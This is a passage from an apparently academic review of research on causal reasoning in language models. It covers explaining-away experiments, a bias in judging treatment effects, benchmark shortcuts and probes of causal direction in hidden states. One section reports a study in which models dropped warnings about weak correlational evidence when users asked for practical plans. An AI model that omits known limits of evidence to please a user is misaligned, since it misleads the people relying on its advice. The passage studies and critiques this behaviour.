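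*LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) uses a model to decide whether one type of legal fact leads to another, for example whether forgery leads to acquisition or the reverse. These links help a larger system predict judgments. The links are general claims about types of fact, whereas a court deciding liability needs to know what happened in a particular case.

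*TrafficRAG* (2026) predicts how liability for a traffic accident should be divided, and its predictions improved considerably when the system could look up similar past cases. Accurate liability predictions are weak evidence of causal judgment, because a system can copy the division from a similar crash without working out whether this one would still have happened if a driver had braked.

Researchers could test a model directly by giving it one story and asking separately whether plant B was careless, whether the fish would have lived without its discharge, whether the discharge was a proximate cause of their deaths, and whether B is liable. They would then change one fact at a time. Lowering the lethal amount from 120 to 80 kilograms should change the but-for answer, because plant A's discharge would then be enough to kill the fish. Having a vandal open plant B's tank should not change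 the but-for answer but could change the answer about proximate cause. If judges apply the ordinary concept of cause, as *Proximate Cause Explained* argues, broken rules should also affect the answer about proximate cause from a model that imitates them.

The same story could test whether judgments of fault distort a model's answers about the facts. The information that 90% of plants install a filter may make plant B look more careless for not having one, but it does not change how much solvent kills the fish. If that information made a model more likely to answer that the fish would have lived without B's discharge, its judgment of fault would be affecting even its answer to the but-for test.

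## How models judge causes from evidence, and how the setting changes the answer

A biologist who finds dead fish in the river may not know whether either plant discharged anything. She has to infer the probable cause of the deaths, then decide whether her evidence is strong enough to report. Courts and accusers face the same two tasks when the facts are in dispute. Recent language models infer causes from effects more consistently than people do, and the subject of the story seems to make little difference. What the user asks for strongly affects whether the models mention the limits of the evidence.

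### Reasoning backwards from an effect

Suppose each plant discharges solvent on half of all nights, independently of the other. Either discharge is enough to kill the fish, and nothing else kills them. There are four equally likely kinds of night: neither plant discharges, only A does, only B does, or both do. The fish die on three of these, and A discharges on two of the three, so finding dead fish raises the probability that A discharged from 50% to 67%. If the biologist then learns that B discharged, only two kinds of night remain possible, and A discharges on one of them, so the probability for A falls back to 50%. If she learns instead that B was idle, A must have discharged.

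The fall from 67% to 50% is an example of explaining away. When an effect has occurred, learning that one possible cause was present lowers the probability of the other. Researchers measure it as

EA = P(A discharged | fish dead, B idle) − P(A discharged | fish dead, B discharged),

which here is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Someone who merely associated the two plants and the dead fish with one another would make the opposite inference, and take B's discharge as a sign that A had discharged too.

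The structure is a collider, like the one in the motion-detector stories, and it must satisfy the Markov condition. Under this condition, once we know an event's direct causes, we can learn more about it only from its effects and what follows from them. In a collider, we therefore can't learn anything about one cause from the other until we learn about the effect. If nobody has looked at the fish, learning that B discharged should leave the probability that A did at 50%, and any change is a Markov violation.

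Explaining away also matters when people judge one another. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a 2026 review, gives the example of an essay supporting Fidel Castro. Readers who learn that the writer had to take that side have less reason to think the writer believes it. According to the review, people's judgments in such cases generally move in the right direction, but by less than the mathematical models predict.

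### The same questions for students and models

The psychologists Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann tested 48 students at New York University on colliders from sociology, weather and economics. In one story, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. On a scale from 0 to 100, the students answered 11 kinds of question, such as how likely a society with high mobility and high urbanization was to have low interest in religion. They explained away only weakly and violated the Markov condition by treating the presence of one cause as a sign of the other.

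Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave the same questions to four models. All four rated the effect as more likely when more of its causes were present. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students did, meaning that they lowered their rating of one cause more when the other was present. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro made the associative inference instead, rating one cause as more likely when the other was present.

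A larger study followed. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?*, tested more than 20 models under eight conditions, which combined three changes to the prompt:

- The variables had either their real names or random strings of ten characters, such as "u8jzPde0Ig".
- The prompt contained either only the story or also irrelevant text, such as filler in mock Latin or a sentence about interest rates in a story about something else.
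- The model either answered immediately with a number or reasoned step by step first.

Most models explained away more strongly than people and treated the causes as independent. Irrelevant text made Markov violations more common, though they remained rarer than in people. Step-by-step reasoning made many models' answers more stable, especially those of smaller and older models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from it, since its answers were nearly the same under all eight conditions.

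In Dettki's *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025), a shorter report on the same project, 27 of 30 models explained away to some degree, 24 of them more than people did. Step-by-step reasoning helped models that lacked the effect but slightly weakened it in some that already showed it strongly, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini.

The students saw only the original stories, so nobody knows whether random names or irrelevant text would have changed their answers too.

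### What makes a model look rule-like

The prompts do not give any probabilities, unlike the problems in CLadder, a well-known test of formal causal reasoning. No single number is therefore the right answer. Dettki and colleagues instead looked for assumptions that would make all of a model's answers fit together. They used a formula called a leaky noisy-OR. Applied to the river, it is

P(fish die) = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*₁)^*A*(1 − *m*₂)^*B*,

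where *A* and *B* are 1 if the plant discharges and 0 if it does not. The strengths *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the probabilities that each discharge would kill the fish by itself. The leak *b* is the probability that the fish die from some cause that nobody has mentioned, such as disease. A further parameter gives the probability that each cause is present to begin with.

The researchers measured how closely someone sticks to the stated causes by subtracting the leak from the average strength. The result is near 1 for someone who thinks the stated causes nearly always work and nothing else produces the effect. It is lower for someone who allows for weaker causes or a larger leak. The table shows the consequences for two imaginary biologists, who both think each plant discharges on half of all nights.

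| | Strict biologist (*b* = 0, *m* = 0.9) | Open-minded biologist (*b* = 0.3, *m* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength minus leak | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the fish die if neither plant discharges | 0% | 30% |
| Chance that they die if one plant discharges | 90% | 65% |
| Chance that A discharged, given dead fish and B idle | 100% | 68% |
| Chance that A discharged, given dead fish and B discharging | 52% | 56% |
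| Explaining away | 0.48 | 0.12 |

Most models resemble the strict biologist, while people are closer to the open-minded one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash scored close to 1 on the summary measure. A few models scored lower than people when they had to answer immediately, but matched or slightly exceeded them after reasoning step by step. In Dettki's results, the models that explained away strongly and respected independence had leaks of at most 0.1 and strengths between 0.75 and 0.99.

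Both biologists in the table follow the rules of probability exactly, so weak explaining away is not necessarily a mistake and can reflect a belief that something else may have killed the fish. Once she learned that B was idle, the strict biologist would be certain that A had discharged, which would be a serious error if the river also had a disease outbreak. Markov violations are harder to justify, because no choice of leak and strengths in this formula can produce them. But as *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* points out, people may be adding their own causes to the story. If they suspect that cheap solvent leads both plants to discharge on the same nights, one discharge is evidence of the other.

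The difference between models and people may therefore come from how they read the question. The prompts did not specify whether to consider unmentioned causes, and a model may treat the story as a self-contained exercise. The response format may also have mattered. The students used a slider that started at 50, and Dettki and colleagues noted in the study of four models that this could have drawn answers towards the middle. That would make the students' causes look weaker and their leak larger. Neither explanation requires people and models to have different concepts of cause, since the same concept is compatible with a leak of any size.

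When Dettki fitted the formula to ten of the questions and used it to predict the answers to the remaining one, it accounted for about 94% of the variation in people's answers and up to 99% in Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This is good evidence that Gemini's answers follow from one consistent picture of the causes, but it does not establish that Gemini computes anything like the formula internally.

### Sociology, weather and the economy

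If a model reasoned about causes differently in each subject, its fitted parameters should change with the subject. The larger study by Dettki and colleagues found no significant difference between the three subjects in any model's answers. The lowest corrected *p*-value was 0.146, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and every other model's was at least 0.742. The researchers then combined the subjects before fitting the formula, so they did not report separate parameters for each one.

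Their test compared the overall spread of a model's answers in each subject, so it could miss differences on particular questions. If a model gave 80 to one question and 40 to another in economics, and the reverse in sociology, the spread would be the same in both subjects. Separate parameters would reveal the change.

The earlier study of four models did fit each subject separately, using a slightly different formula, and Dettki and colleagues concluded there that models relied on knowledge of the subject more than people did. On a scale from −3 to 3, the fitted strengths of the two causes in a story differed by 0.12 for the average student and by at least 0.45 for each model. The models' fitted strengths also varied more from one version of the stories to another. The versions differed in the direction of the causal effects as well as in subject. For example, high urbanization raised mobility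 in some versions and lowered it in others.

However, varying strengths are weak evidence for separate concepts, because someone with a single concept of cause can still think that cities affect mobility more than religion does. Stronger evidence would be a model that explained away in economics but reasoned associatively in sociology. The fitted strengths do not show that pattern, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered consistently with real and random names, which counts against it, at least for that model.

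All three subjects are sciences, and their stories describe general laws. A model could use one procedure for all of them and still have separate concepts for blame and liability. Researchers could extend the test with a collider in which either drunkenness or brake failure could have caused a crash. They could present it as part of a mechanic's report, a lawsuit and a moral accusation, and ask each time how likely it is that the driver was drunk. If the facts are the same, learning of the brake failure should lower that probability by the same amount in all three. If it fell less in the accusation, researchers could check whether the model had assumed different causal strengths or had stopped explaining away.

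### Finding a cause that is not there

The collider prompts state which things cause which. Scientists usually have to work that out from data, and some models have done badly at this even in a very simple case. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, wrote 1,000 lists of between 20 and 100 patients, recording whether each patient received a treatment and whether they recovered. In every list, recovery was equally common with and without the treatment. If 40 of 100 treated patients recover and so do 40 of 100 untreated patients, then

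P(recovery | treatment) − P(recovery | no treatment) = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0,

and the data give no reason to think that the treatment works.

The models rated each treatment's effectiveness on a scale from 0 (ineffective) through 50 (quite effective) to 100 (totally effective). GPT-4o mini's ratings averaged 75.7, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 40.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 33.1. GPT-4o mini never answered 0, and even Gemini 1.5 Pro did so only 20.5% of the time. The treatments included established drugs, alternative medicine, invented names such as "Glimber medicine", and placeholders such as "Medicine Y". Ratings were no lower for the invented names and placeholders, so prior knowledge about real drugs cannot explain the result.

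Carro and colleagues take this as support for the view that models reproduce causal language without understanding causation. That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because it included no treatments that worked. A model that gave 75 to useless treatments and 95 to effective ones would be badly calibrated but sensitive to the data, while one that gave 75 to both would be ignoring the data. The researchers also note that models may avoid the ends of a rating scale. They did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, which would have let the models count the patients. They also did not test people on the same lists, although people often see effects in such data too.

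The prompts may have contributed to the error by asking the model to act as a doctor or medical researcher assessing a treatment. A doctor usually has to decide what to do, and requests for practical advice can change how models treat evidence.

### Academic questions and practical advice

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether four models would point out that a correlation does not establish a cause. The models, tested in May 2026, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The six scenarios were about organisations adopting generative AI, and each had an academic and a practical version. Each model answered each version ten times in separate sessions, for 480 answers in total.

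In one academic prompt, firms that invested more in generative AI had cut more staff, with a correlation of 0.61, and the question was whether this showed that AI causes staff cuts. The correlation could equally arise because large firms both invest more and cut more. The practical prompt was a question about how to structure a proposal to management that presented AI as a way to reduce staff.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored the answers from 0 to 3. An answer scored 0 if it treated the correlation as causal and 1 if it added only a vague reservation. It scored 2 if it named a specific problem, such as another factor that could explain the correlation, and 3 if it also discussed what would settle the question, such as a control group. Okumura counted scores of 2 or 3 as cautious.

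In a second experiment, the models answered the practical prompts again and then received one more message: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The last column of the table gives the share of cautious answers after that reminder.

| Model | Cautious, academic | Cautious, practical | Practical: report-writing scenario | Practical: other five scenarios | Cautious after the reminder |
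|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 50 | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 10 of 10 | 1 of 50 | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 50 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 4 of 10 | 0 of 50 | 73.3% |

After the reminder, 71.4% of the practical answers that had not been cautious at first became cautious for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 98.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 100% for GPT 5.5. The models were clearly able to identify the problems with the evidence. Okumura suggests that training models to be helpful leads them to leave these problems out when someone wants a plan.

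The study describes both versions of each scenario as presenting the same statistics, but its full prompts show that this is true of only one scenario. In the practical version of that scenario, the user mentions a firm whose report-writing time fell by 40% after it adopted AI, and asks how to judge whether to follow its example. The other five practical prompts leave out the figures. In one, the user says only that the company wants to use AI agents to improve efficiency and asks, "Where should we start?" Each session was separate, so a model answering that question had not been shown the correlation it was supposed to doubt.

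When the practical prompt included the figures, three of the four models were cautious every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was cautious in only four of ten answers, so the practical setting may have affected that model even with the figures. The report-writing prompt also differed in asking how to judge the matter, whereas the others asked for a plan, an argument or an explanation. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the missing figures from that of the request.

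The scoring adds to the difficulty, because an answer that gives sensible first steps for a pilot project could score 0 or 1 for not discussing confounding factors, even if it makes no claim about what AI caused elsewhere. The academic prompts, by contrast, told the models to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the reminder used the same words. A more neutral reminder, such as a request to think again, would have shown whether the models could recover without that hint.

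The result is also limited because all the prompts were in Japanese and Claude Opus 4.7 graded its own answers along with the other models'. Okumura scored 50 of Claude's practical answers without seeing the automatic scores and agreed with 90% of those scores, but did not check the other models' answers this way. The six scenarios provide no direct evidence about medicine, pollution or other fields where a mistaken causal claim could injure someone.

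### Standards, concepts and what a model leaves out

Different standards of evidence could reasonably explain part of the difference. A manager can sensibly try a cheap piece of software on evidence that would not justify a scientific paper. Courts also use different standards without changing what a cause is. In many legal systems, a civil claimant must show that a fact is more likely than not, while a criminal prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. But if a model were knowingly applying a lower standard, its answers could be expected to describe the evidence as weak and the trial as still worth running. Such answers would often count as cautious, and the action-oriented prompts almost never produced cautious answers.

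The simplest explanation is that a model has one concept of cause, judges the evidence in the same way throughout, and mentions its weaknesses only when they seem relevant to the request. This fits the finding that three models remained cautious in the practical prompt that included figures and asked for a judgment. The quick recovery does not rule out separate concepts, however. An academic prompt might activate a concept of cause that requires controlled comparison, while a practical prompt activates one that requires only a useful association. The word "causal" in the reminder might then switch the model from one concept to the other.

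Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving a model the same figures in both settings and asking how likely adopting AI is to reduce a firm's labour costs, and whether the firm should adopt it.

- If the estimate were higher in the practical setting, the setting would be affecting the causal judgment itself, as separate concepts would predict, although a wish to please the user could have the same effect.
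- If the estimate stayed the same but the model recommended action at a lower probability, it would be applying a different standard.
- If only the warnings disappeared, the setting would be changing what the model expresses.

The river example could also be used to test the law. Researchers could show a model data in which fish deaths rise with solvent levels, then have it advise a biologist, a plant manager and a judge on whether solvent killed the fish. A higher estimate for the judge than for the biologist would be more relevant to the three views than any difference between academics and managers, because it would compare law with science, two of the domains in which people use the word "cause".

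### Subject matter or wording?

Broader tests of causal ability often cover several fields, but few separate the effect of the field from the effect of how the questions are written. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on texts from 12 collections, covering medicine, finance, news and general topics. The models had to decide whether a text stated a causal link and, if it did, pick out the cause and the effect, whereas causal discovery usually means inferring causes from data. The best average score was 49.6% for detecting links and 47.1% for picking out the cause and the effect.

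The researchers grouped the texts by wording. "The fracture was caused by the fall" contains an explicit causal marker, while "Smoking damages the lungs" does not. Other texts put the cause and the effect in separate sentences, as in "The patient has an infection. His temperature rose." Twelve of the 13 models were worse at detecting causal links in these unmarked pairs than in pairs with a marker.

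Whether markers help models detect causation within a single sentence depends on the measure used. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the best model at detection, correctly classified 65% of the marked sentences and 76% of the unmarked ones when it reasoned step by step. But about half of the marked sentences were causal, compared with under a third of the unmarked ones, so always answering "no" would have scored 69% on the unmarked set. On a measure that gives no credit for correctly answering "no", the model did better with markers, at 0.75 against 0.69. The marked set also deliberately included tricky sentences such as "The cause of the rash is unknown", which would mislead a model that looked only for the word "cause".

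Anuyah and colleagues did not report accuracy for each field, and the mix of fields differed between kinds of wording, so their results cannot show whether a medical text is harder than a financial text with the same wording. Many of the low scores also reflect missing answers. With the simplest prompt, a small DeepSeek model gave usable answers for only 74 of 729 marked sentences. About 59% of those answers were correct, but its accuracy across all 729 sentences was 6%.

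Other benchmarks do report results by subject. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) tests whether models can tell when one statement explains another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.32 in biology, 0.37 in physics, 0.53 in mathematics and 0.58 in economics. *CLEAR-3K* attributes the low biology score to the greater number of interacting causes in that subject. That may be right, but which subjects were hard varied by model. In history, Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.23 and Meta's Llama models 0.56, which suggests that what a model learned in training matters as well as the subject. Mathematics is also an odd test of causal ability, because one theorem can explain another without causing it.

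In policy research, the differences between subjects are smaller. *InterveneBench* (2026) tests whether models can design studies of the effects of social policies. GPT-5.1's overall score ranged from 0.541 for macroeconomics to 0.614 for public health, with between 2 and 17 studies in each field. Its accuracy at choosing the right kind of causal model varied more with the method the study needed. It was 57.1% for studies that compare changes over time between affected and unaffected groups, and 40.0% for those that rely on an outside factor that influences who receives a policy. These results use different measures and small samples, but they give little support to the idea that GPT-5.1 reasons differently about each field.

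Stable scores across subjects would fit the single-concept and shared-core views, but a model can also get them by remembering facts. *EconCausal* (2025) tests whether models can tell if one economic factor raises or lowers another in a given setting. Models did well when the setting was explicit, but when it changed, they tended to keep the original direction of effect. For example, a model that had learned that a subsidy raised employment in one country might predict the same for a country where it would not.

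Wording can affect the answers even when the causal facts stay the same. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) found that models' causal inferences were highly sensitive to features such as word order and repeated information. Some standard tests are also in models' training data. In a memorisation test in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025), a model reproduced every causal link in a small, widely used network about cancer, though none of the links were in the prompt. A model that had memorised the links in medicine, economics and law could score equally well in all three without a common way of judging causes.

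## Causal direction in models' hidden states

A model's answers can fit all three views of causal concepts, so telling the views apart takes evidence from inside the model. The most direct evidence concerns causal direction, meaning which of two events caused the other. Direction is only a small part of causal structure. Accusers, judges and biologists all agree that the solvent release caused the fish deaths and not the reverse, whatever they think of plant B's permit. If a model used the same direction signal in all three settings, that would count against the separate-concepts view, but it would not show whether the model has a single concept or a shared core.

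### Questions that contradict common sense

Much of this work uses CLadder, a collection of yes-or-no questions that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a program generates each question from a causal graph (a diagram of what affects what) and a query about that graph. It computes the correct answer by formal rules and uses a template to turn the graph and query into English.

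The questions have three levels of difficulty. The first level is about statistical association, such as whether dead fish are more common on nights when a plant discharges. The second is about what would happen if someone made the plant discharge. The third is about what would have happened if it had not discharged, as in the but-for test.

The questions also vary in content. According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), commonsense questions come from examples in the literature on causation. Anti-commonsense questions state unexpected links, such as ear shape affecting tar deposits in the lungs. Nonsense questions use invented words, as in "zory affects gwet". A model can answer many commonsense questions from memory, but it needs the information in the prompt to answer the other two kinds.

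It may not need much of that information, however. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found shortcuts in the questions that CLadder's program generates. Many questions give two probabilities, such as a 10% chance of dead fish without a discharge and a 70% chance with one, and ask whether discharging raises the chance. Comparing the two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" almost always gives the right answer without the graph. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% accuracy using only surface features like these. Deleting the background conditions and the causal graph from the questions lowered the accuracy of five leading language models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

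High accuracy on CLadder is therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning. A probe that recovers CLadder's correct answers from hidden states is also weak evidence, because it could be detecting the shortcuts.

### A probe for direction

Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, can learn causal structure from data. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes a transformer that predicts numerical data. Shifting each input changed the network's predictions in ways that closely matched the dependencies the researchers had extracted from it by another method. The match was closer where the network had learned the causal graph more accurately. But a network can learn a causal graph without a concept of cause that applies to new subjects.

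Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, looked for causal direction in language models. They tested seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, along with Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B. (Their text counts eight models, but their full results cover these nine.)

They began with pairs of prompts that were identical except that one asked whether event *c* causes event *e* and the other asked whether *e* causes *c*. For each prompt, they recorded the hidden state at the last token, just before the model would answer. They trained a linear probe on commonsense items only, then applied it unchanged to 80 anti-commonsense items. They compared the probe's accuracy with that of the model's own answer, which they took to be whichever of "yes" and "no" the model gave the higher probability.

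The probe's accuracy was at least 0.969 in every model, while the accuracy of the models' own answers ranged from 0.350 to 0.525. The gap was about as large in the biggest model as in the small ones. The choice of layer made little difference, since the probe still scored at least 0.919 at two layers fixed in advance. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer that the prompt supports but give common-sense answers in their output. They call this "causal tongue-tie".

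The spoken answers show little sign of common sense, though. These items are built to contradict it, so a model that always followed common sense would score near 0, not near 0.5. Two of the models said "yes" to all 80 items and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen said "yes" to 92.5% of them, while the 32-billion-parameter version did so for only 18.8%. Qwen2.5 7B scored just 53.7% on commonsense items, where common sense would have helped. Clarke and colleagues similarly found that Qwen2.5 3B scored 52.1% on CLadder questions overall. The simplest explanation is that these models answer such questions badly whatever the content.

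The two scores also seem to measure performance on different tasks. A score of 0.969 is impossible on 80 items, because 77 correct answers give 0.963 and 78 give 0.975, but 155 correct out of 160 rounds to 0.969. This suggests that Ding and Zhang scored the probe on both prompts in each pair, so it had to tell the forward question from the reversed one. The spoken scores are all multiples of 1/80, and the correct answer was "yes" for 47.5% of those items. If the models had been answering whether the stated cause produces the stated effect, "yes" would have been correct every time. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label for direction is partly confounded with the format of the question.

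### What the models say when asked about direction

In a later experiment, Ding and Zhang asked the models about causal direction in several ways, and the correct answer was always that *c* causes *e*. This makes the comparison with the probe fairer. The table shows how often two of the Qwen2.5 models gave that answer for the 80 anti-commonsense items.

| Form of the question | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
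|---|---|---|
| Did *c* cause *e*? | 26.3% | 68.8% |
| The same question about a "real" cause | 11.3% | 23.7% |
| Give the arrow between *c* and *e* | 71.3% | 97.5% |
| Choose A or B: *c* → *e* or *e* → *c* | 98.8% | 100% |

Both models could pick the correct causal direction when given a choice between two arrows. The correct arrow was apparently always option A, so a preference for the first option may have helped. That preference cannot fully explain the result, because Qwen2.5 7B scored below 40% when "Yes, *c* causes *e*" was option A and "No" was option B.

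Ding and Zhang interpret the low scores as a failure to express what the model encodes. But the questions also differ in meaning. Someone asked whether ear shape is a real cause of tar in the lungs can sensibly say "no", even after reading a story in which it is, but someone choosing between two arrows has no option to reject both. The models may be distinguishing what the story states from what is true. The larger model's sharp drop in score when the question includes the word "real" supports this reading.

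In that case, the models would start from one representation of the story and give different causal judgments as the question changed. A shared core would behave this way, although the question here changes from fiction to fact rather than from blame to biology.

### Causation or just the right answer?

A probe that separates "Does *c* cause *e*?" from "Does *e* cause *c*?" might be detecting causal direction. It might instead be detecting whether the question agrees with the text, or which answer the model is about to give. Ding and Zhang ran several controls relevant to these possibilities.

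One control gave each pair of events a random label and trained a new probe on those labels. The new probe's average accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.69. The real probe was far more accurate, so memorising which events went together cannot explain its success. This control does not test whether the real probe relied on question format, because the forward and reversed questions about each pair had the same label.

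In another control, they fed hidden states from earlier layers directly into the model's last step, which turns a hidden state into next-token probabilities. This gave the correct answer with an accuracy of only 0.500 to 0.583. So the probe was not simply reading a "yes" or "no" that the model had already prepared in its usual output format.

Further controls tested whether the probe relied on causal words. In Qwen2.5 14B, it still classified all 20 direct links as causal when the researchers removed the causal verbs. It rejected all 20 false links when the text contained the claim that *a* causes *b* but the evidence contradicted it. With the original template, however, the probe also classified *a* as a cause of *b* in all 20 cases where the two merely had a common cause. A biologist would count that as a serious error, like concluding that one plant made the other discharge when cheap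 solvent had led both to do so.

Ding and Zhang therefore wrote stricter items that compared direct causes with common causes, mere correlations and misleading causal language. Some items had the same observed statistics and differed only in what happened when someone intervened. New probes for Qwen2.5 14B classified all of these correctly, with 24 items of each kind.

This is the best evidence that a probe can separate causation from association. It is weaker evidence that a probe can separate causation from the correct answer, because the answer was "yes" exactly when there was a direct link. The model's stated answers were also all correct, so a probe that only detected the upcoming "yes" or "no" would have scored just as well. This test showed no gap between the probe and the model's answers, although the paper says the gap survived it.

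One result does count against the idea that the probe was only reading the model's upcoming answer. Ding and Zhang trained the probe without either kind of item with matched statistics, then tested it on the direct links among those items. Its accuracy fell to 0.083, although the model answered all of them correctly. A probe that read the upcoming answer should have succeeded too, so this one had apparently learned something specific to the kinds of item in its training set.

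None of these controls uses questions that have a direction but no causation. For example, a story could state that a mill is north of a bridge, and researchers could ask both whether the mill is north of the bridge and whether the bridge is north of the mill. If a probe trained on causal questions also separated these two questions, it would be detecting agreement between the question and the text. If it failed to separate them but worked on new causal stories, the case that it detects causal content would be much stronger.

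### Does the model use what the probe reads?

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against inferring that a direction controls a model's behaviour just because a probe can read it. Ding and Zhang ran three interventions at the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B.

They first removed the direction along which the commonsense pairs differed most. If *v* is that direction, with length 1, and *h* is the hidden state, the new state is

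*h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*.

To measure the effect, they compared the model's probabilities for the next token after the forward and reversed questions. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*(*t*) log[*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)],

where *p*(*t*) and *q*(*t*) are the probabilities of token *t* after the two questions, and the sum covers all tokens. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical. Removing the direction cut *D* by 96.3% across 30 pairs, while removing a random direction made almost no difference.

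The model's output depends on this direction. But the result is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers chose the direction that best captured the difference between such pairs and removed it just before the model produced its output, which left little that could make the outputs differ. *D* also covers every possible next token, so a fall in *D* does not show that the model's choice between "yes" and "no" depended on causal direction.

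A comparison with nonsense items is more informative. Ding and Zhang fitted a second direction on pairs with invented words, which they treat as a control that should contain no relevant information. Removing this direction from the commonsense pairs cut *D* by only 31.7%. The nonsense questions also state what causes what, so an abstract representation of causal direction should appear in both sets. The modest effect suggests that, at this layer, much of what separates the commonsense pairs is specific to their content or wording.

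The second intervention kept the commonsense direction and shifted the hidden state along it. Accuracy on the 80 anti-commonsense items was 50.0% before the shift, 51.2% after a shift to the average for commonsense items, and 48.7% after a larger shift. With so few items, the test could not reliably detect changes smaller than about ten percentage points. The shift to the commonsense average was also small, about half the usual spread among items.

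The third intervention used 42 anti-commonsense items that the model had answered wrongly. It replaced each item's hidden state at the last token with the one from a commonsense item that the model had answered correctly. The two items nearly always had the same type of causal graph.

| State copied into the wrongly answered item | Correct answers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| The item's own state | 0 (0%) |
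| Its own state plus the average difference between the pairs | 8 (19.0%) |
| The state from a random other item | 13 (31.0%) |
| The state from a matched commonsense item | 24 (57.1%) |

Ding and Zhang conclude that the copied state is enough to correct more than half of the wrong answers. But they copied it after the model's last block, where the only remaining step converts the state into probabilities for the next token. The model should therefore have repeated whatever answer it gave to the commonsense item. If so, 57.1% is the share of pairs in which the two items happened to have the same correct answer. Copying a state from a middle layer would be a better test, because the model would still have to combine it with the new story.

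Steering along a readable direction often fails in other settings too. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. The tasks were not about causation, but in one of them the correct answer conflicted with something the model had already learned, much as in anti-commonsense questions. Probes could read the correct answer almost perfectly after only 1,000 training steps. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, and in four early ones it made the answers worse.

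A property that the probe can read this early in training may depend on surface features of the text, since the model has learned little else by then. The 12-billion-parameter model's output did not reliably reflect the correct answer until the end of training, although the probe could read it all along.

### From smoking to invented words

If a model represents causal direction abstractly, a probe trained on familiar subjects should also work on unfamiliar ones. Ding and Zhang tested this by training a probe on CLadder's commonsense items and applying it to stories from *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025). *CounterBench* contains 1,200 questions about events with invented names such as "Ziklo". In a simple story, *X* causes *V*₁, *V*₁ causes *V*₂ and so on up to *Y*, and the question is whether *Y* would occur without *X*.

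In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe scored 0.844 on 160 prompts about neighbouring events and 0.913 on 160 prompts about events linked through other events. Probes trained on CounterBench itself scored 0.981 and 0.988. These scores are from layer 24, which Ding and Zhang picked after seeing the results. The table gives the scores for other layers.

| Layer | CounterBench, neighbouring events | CounterBench, indirect links | New CLadder commonsense items |
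|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.506 | 0.988 |
| 8 | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.975 |
| 12 | 0.594 | 0.575 | 0.981 |
| 16 | 0.506 | 0.606 | 0.994 |
| 20 | 0.769 | 0.894 | 0.981 |
| 24 | 0.844 | 0.913 | 0.981 |
| 28 | 0.725 | 0.850 | 0.950 |

The choice of layer somewhat inflates the result, but the result does not depend on it, because the last three layers tested all did well. The table is consistent with Ding and Zhang's suggestion that earlier layers encode direction together with the particular events, while later layers encode it more abstractly. It also shows that success on one dataset is a poor guide to success on another, since layer 16 had the best score on CLadder and one of the worst on CounterBench.

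The probe might have been detecting word order instead. CounterBench's stories name each cause before its effect, so a forward question mentions the events in the same order as the story, and a reversed question does not. An experiment with five wordings of the same CLadder items gives mixed evidence. A probe trained on the original wording scored 0.838 on a version in the passive voice. If the passive reversed the word order, word order can't easily explain that score. But a probe trained on the passive version scored only 0.500 on the original, and the average across all pairs of different wordings was 0.672. The experiment used layer 16, so transfer between wordings might be better in the later layers that worked for CounterBench.

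The transfer is evidence of a signal that does not depend on knowing the events. Both the single-concept and shared-core views require such a signal, but the transfer does not show that either view is correct, because neither dataset includes questions about blame or liability. Both contain short artificial stories with explicitly stated causal links. A model with separate concepts could use one representation for such logic exercises and another for deciding who is to blame.

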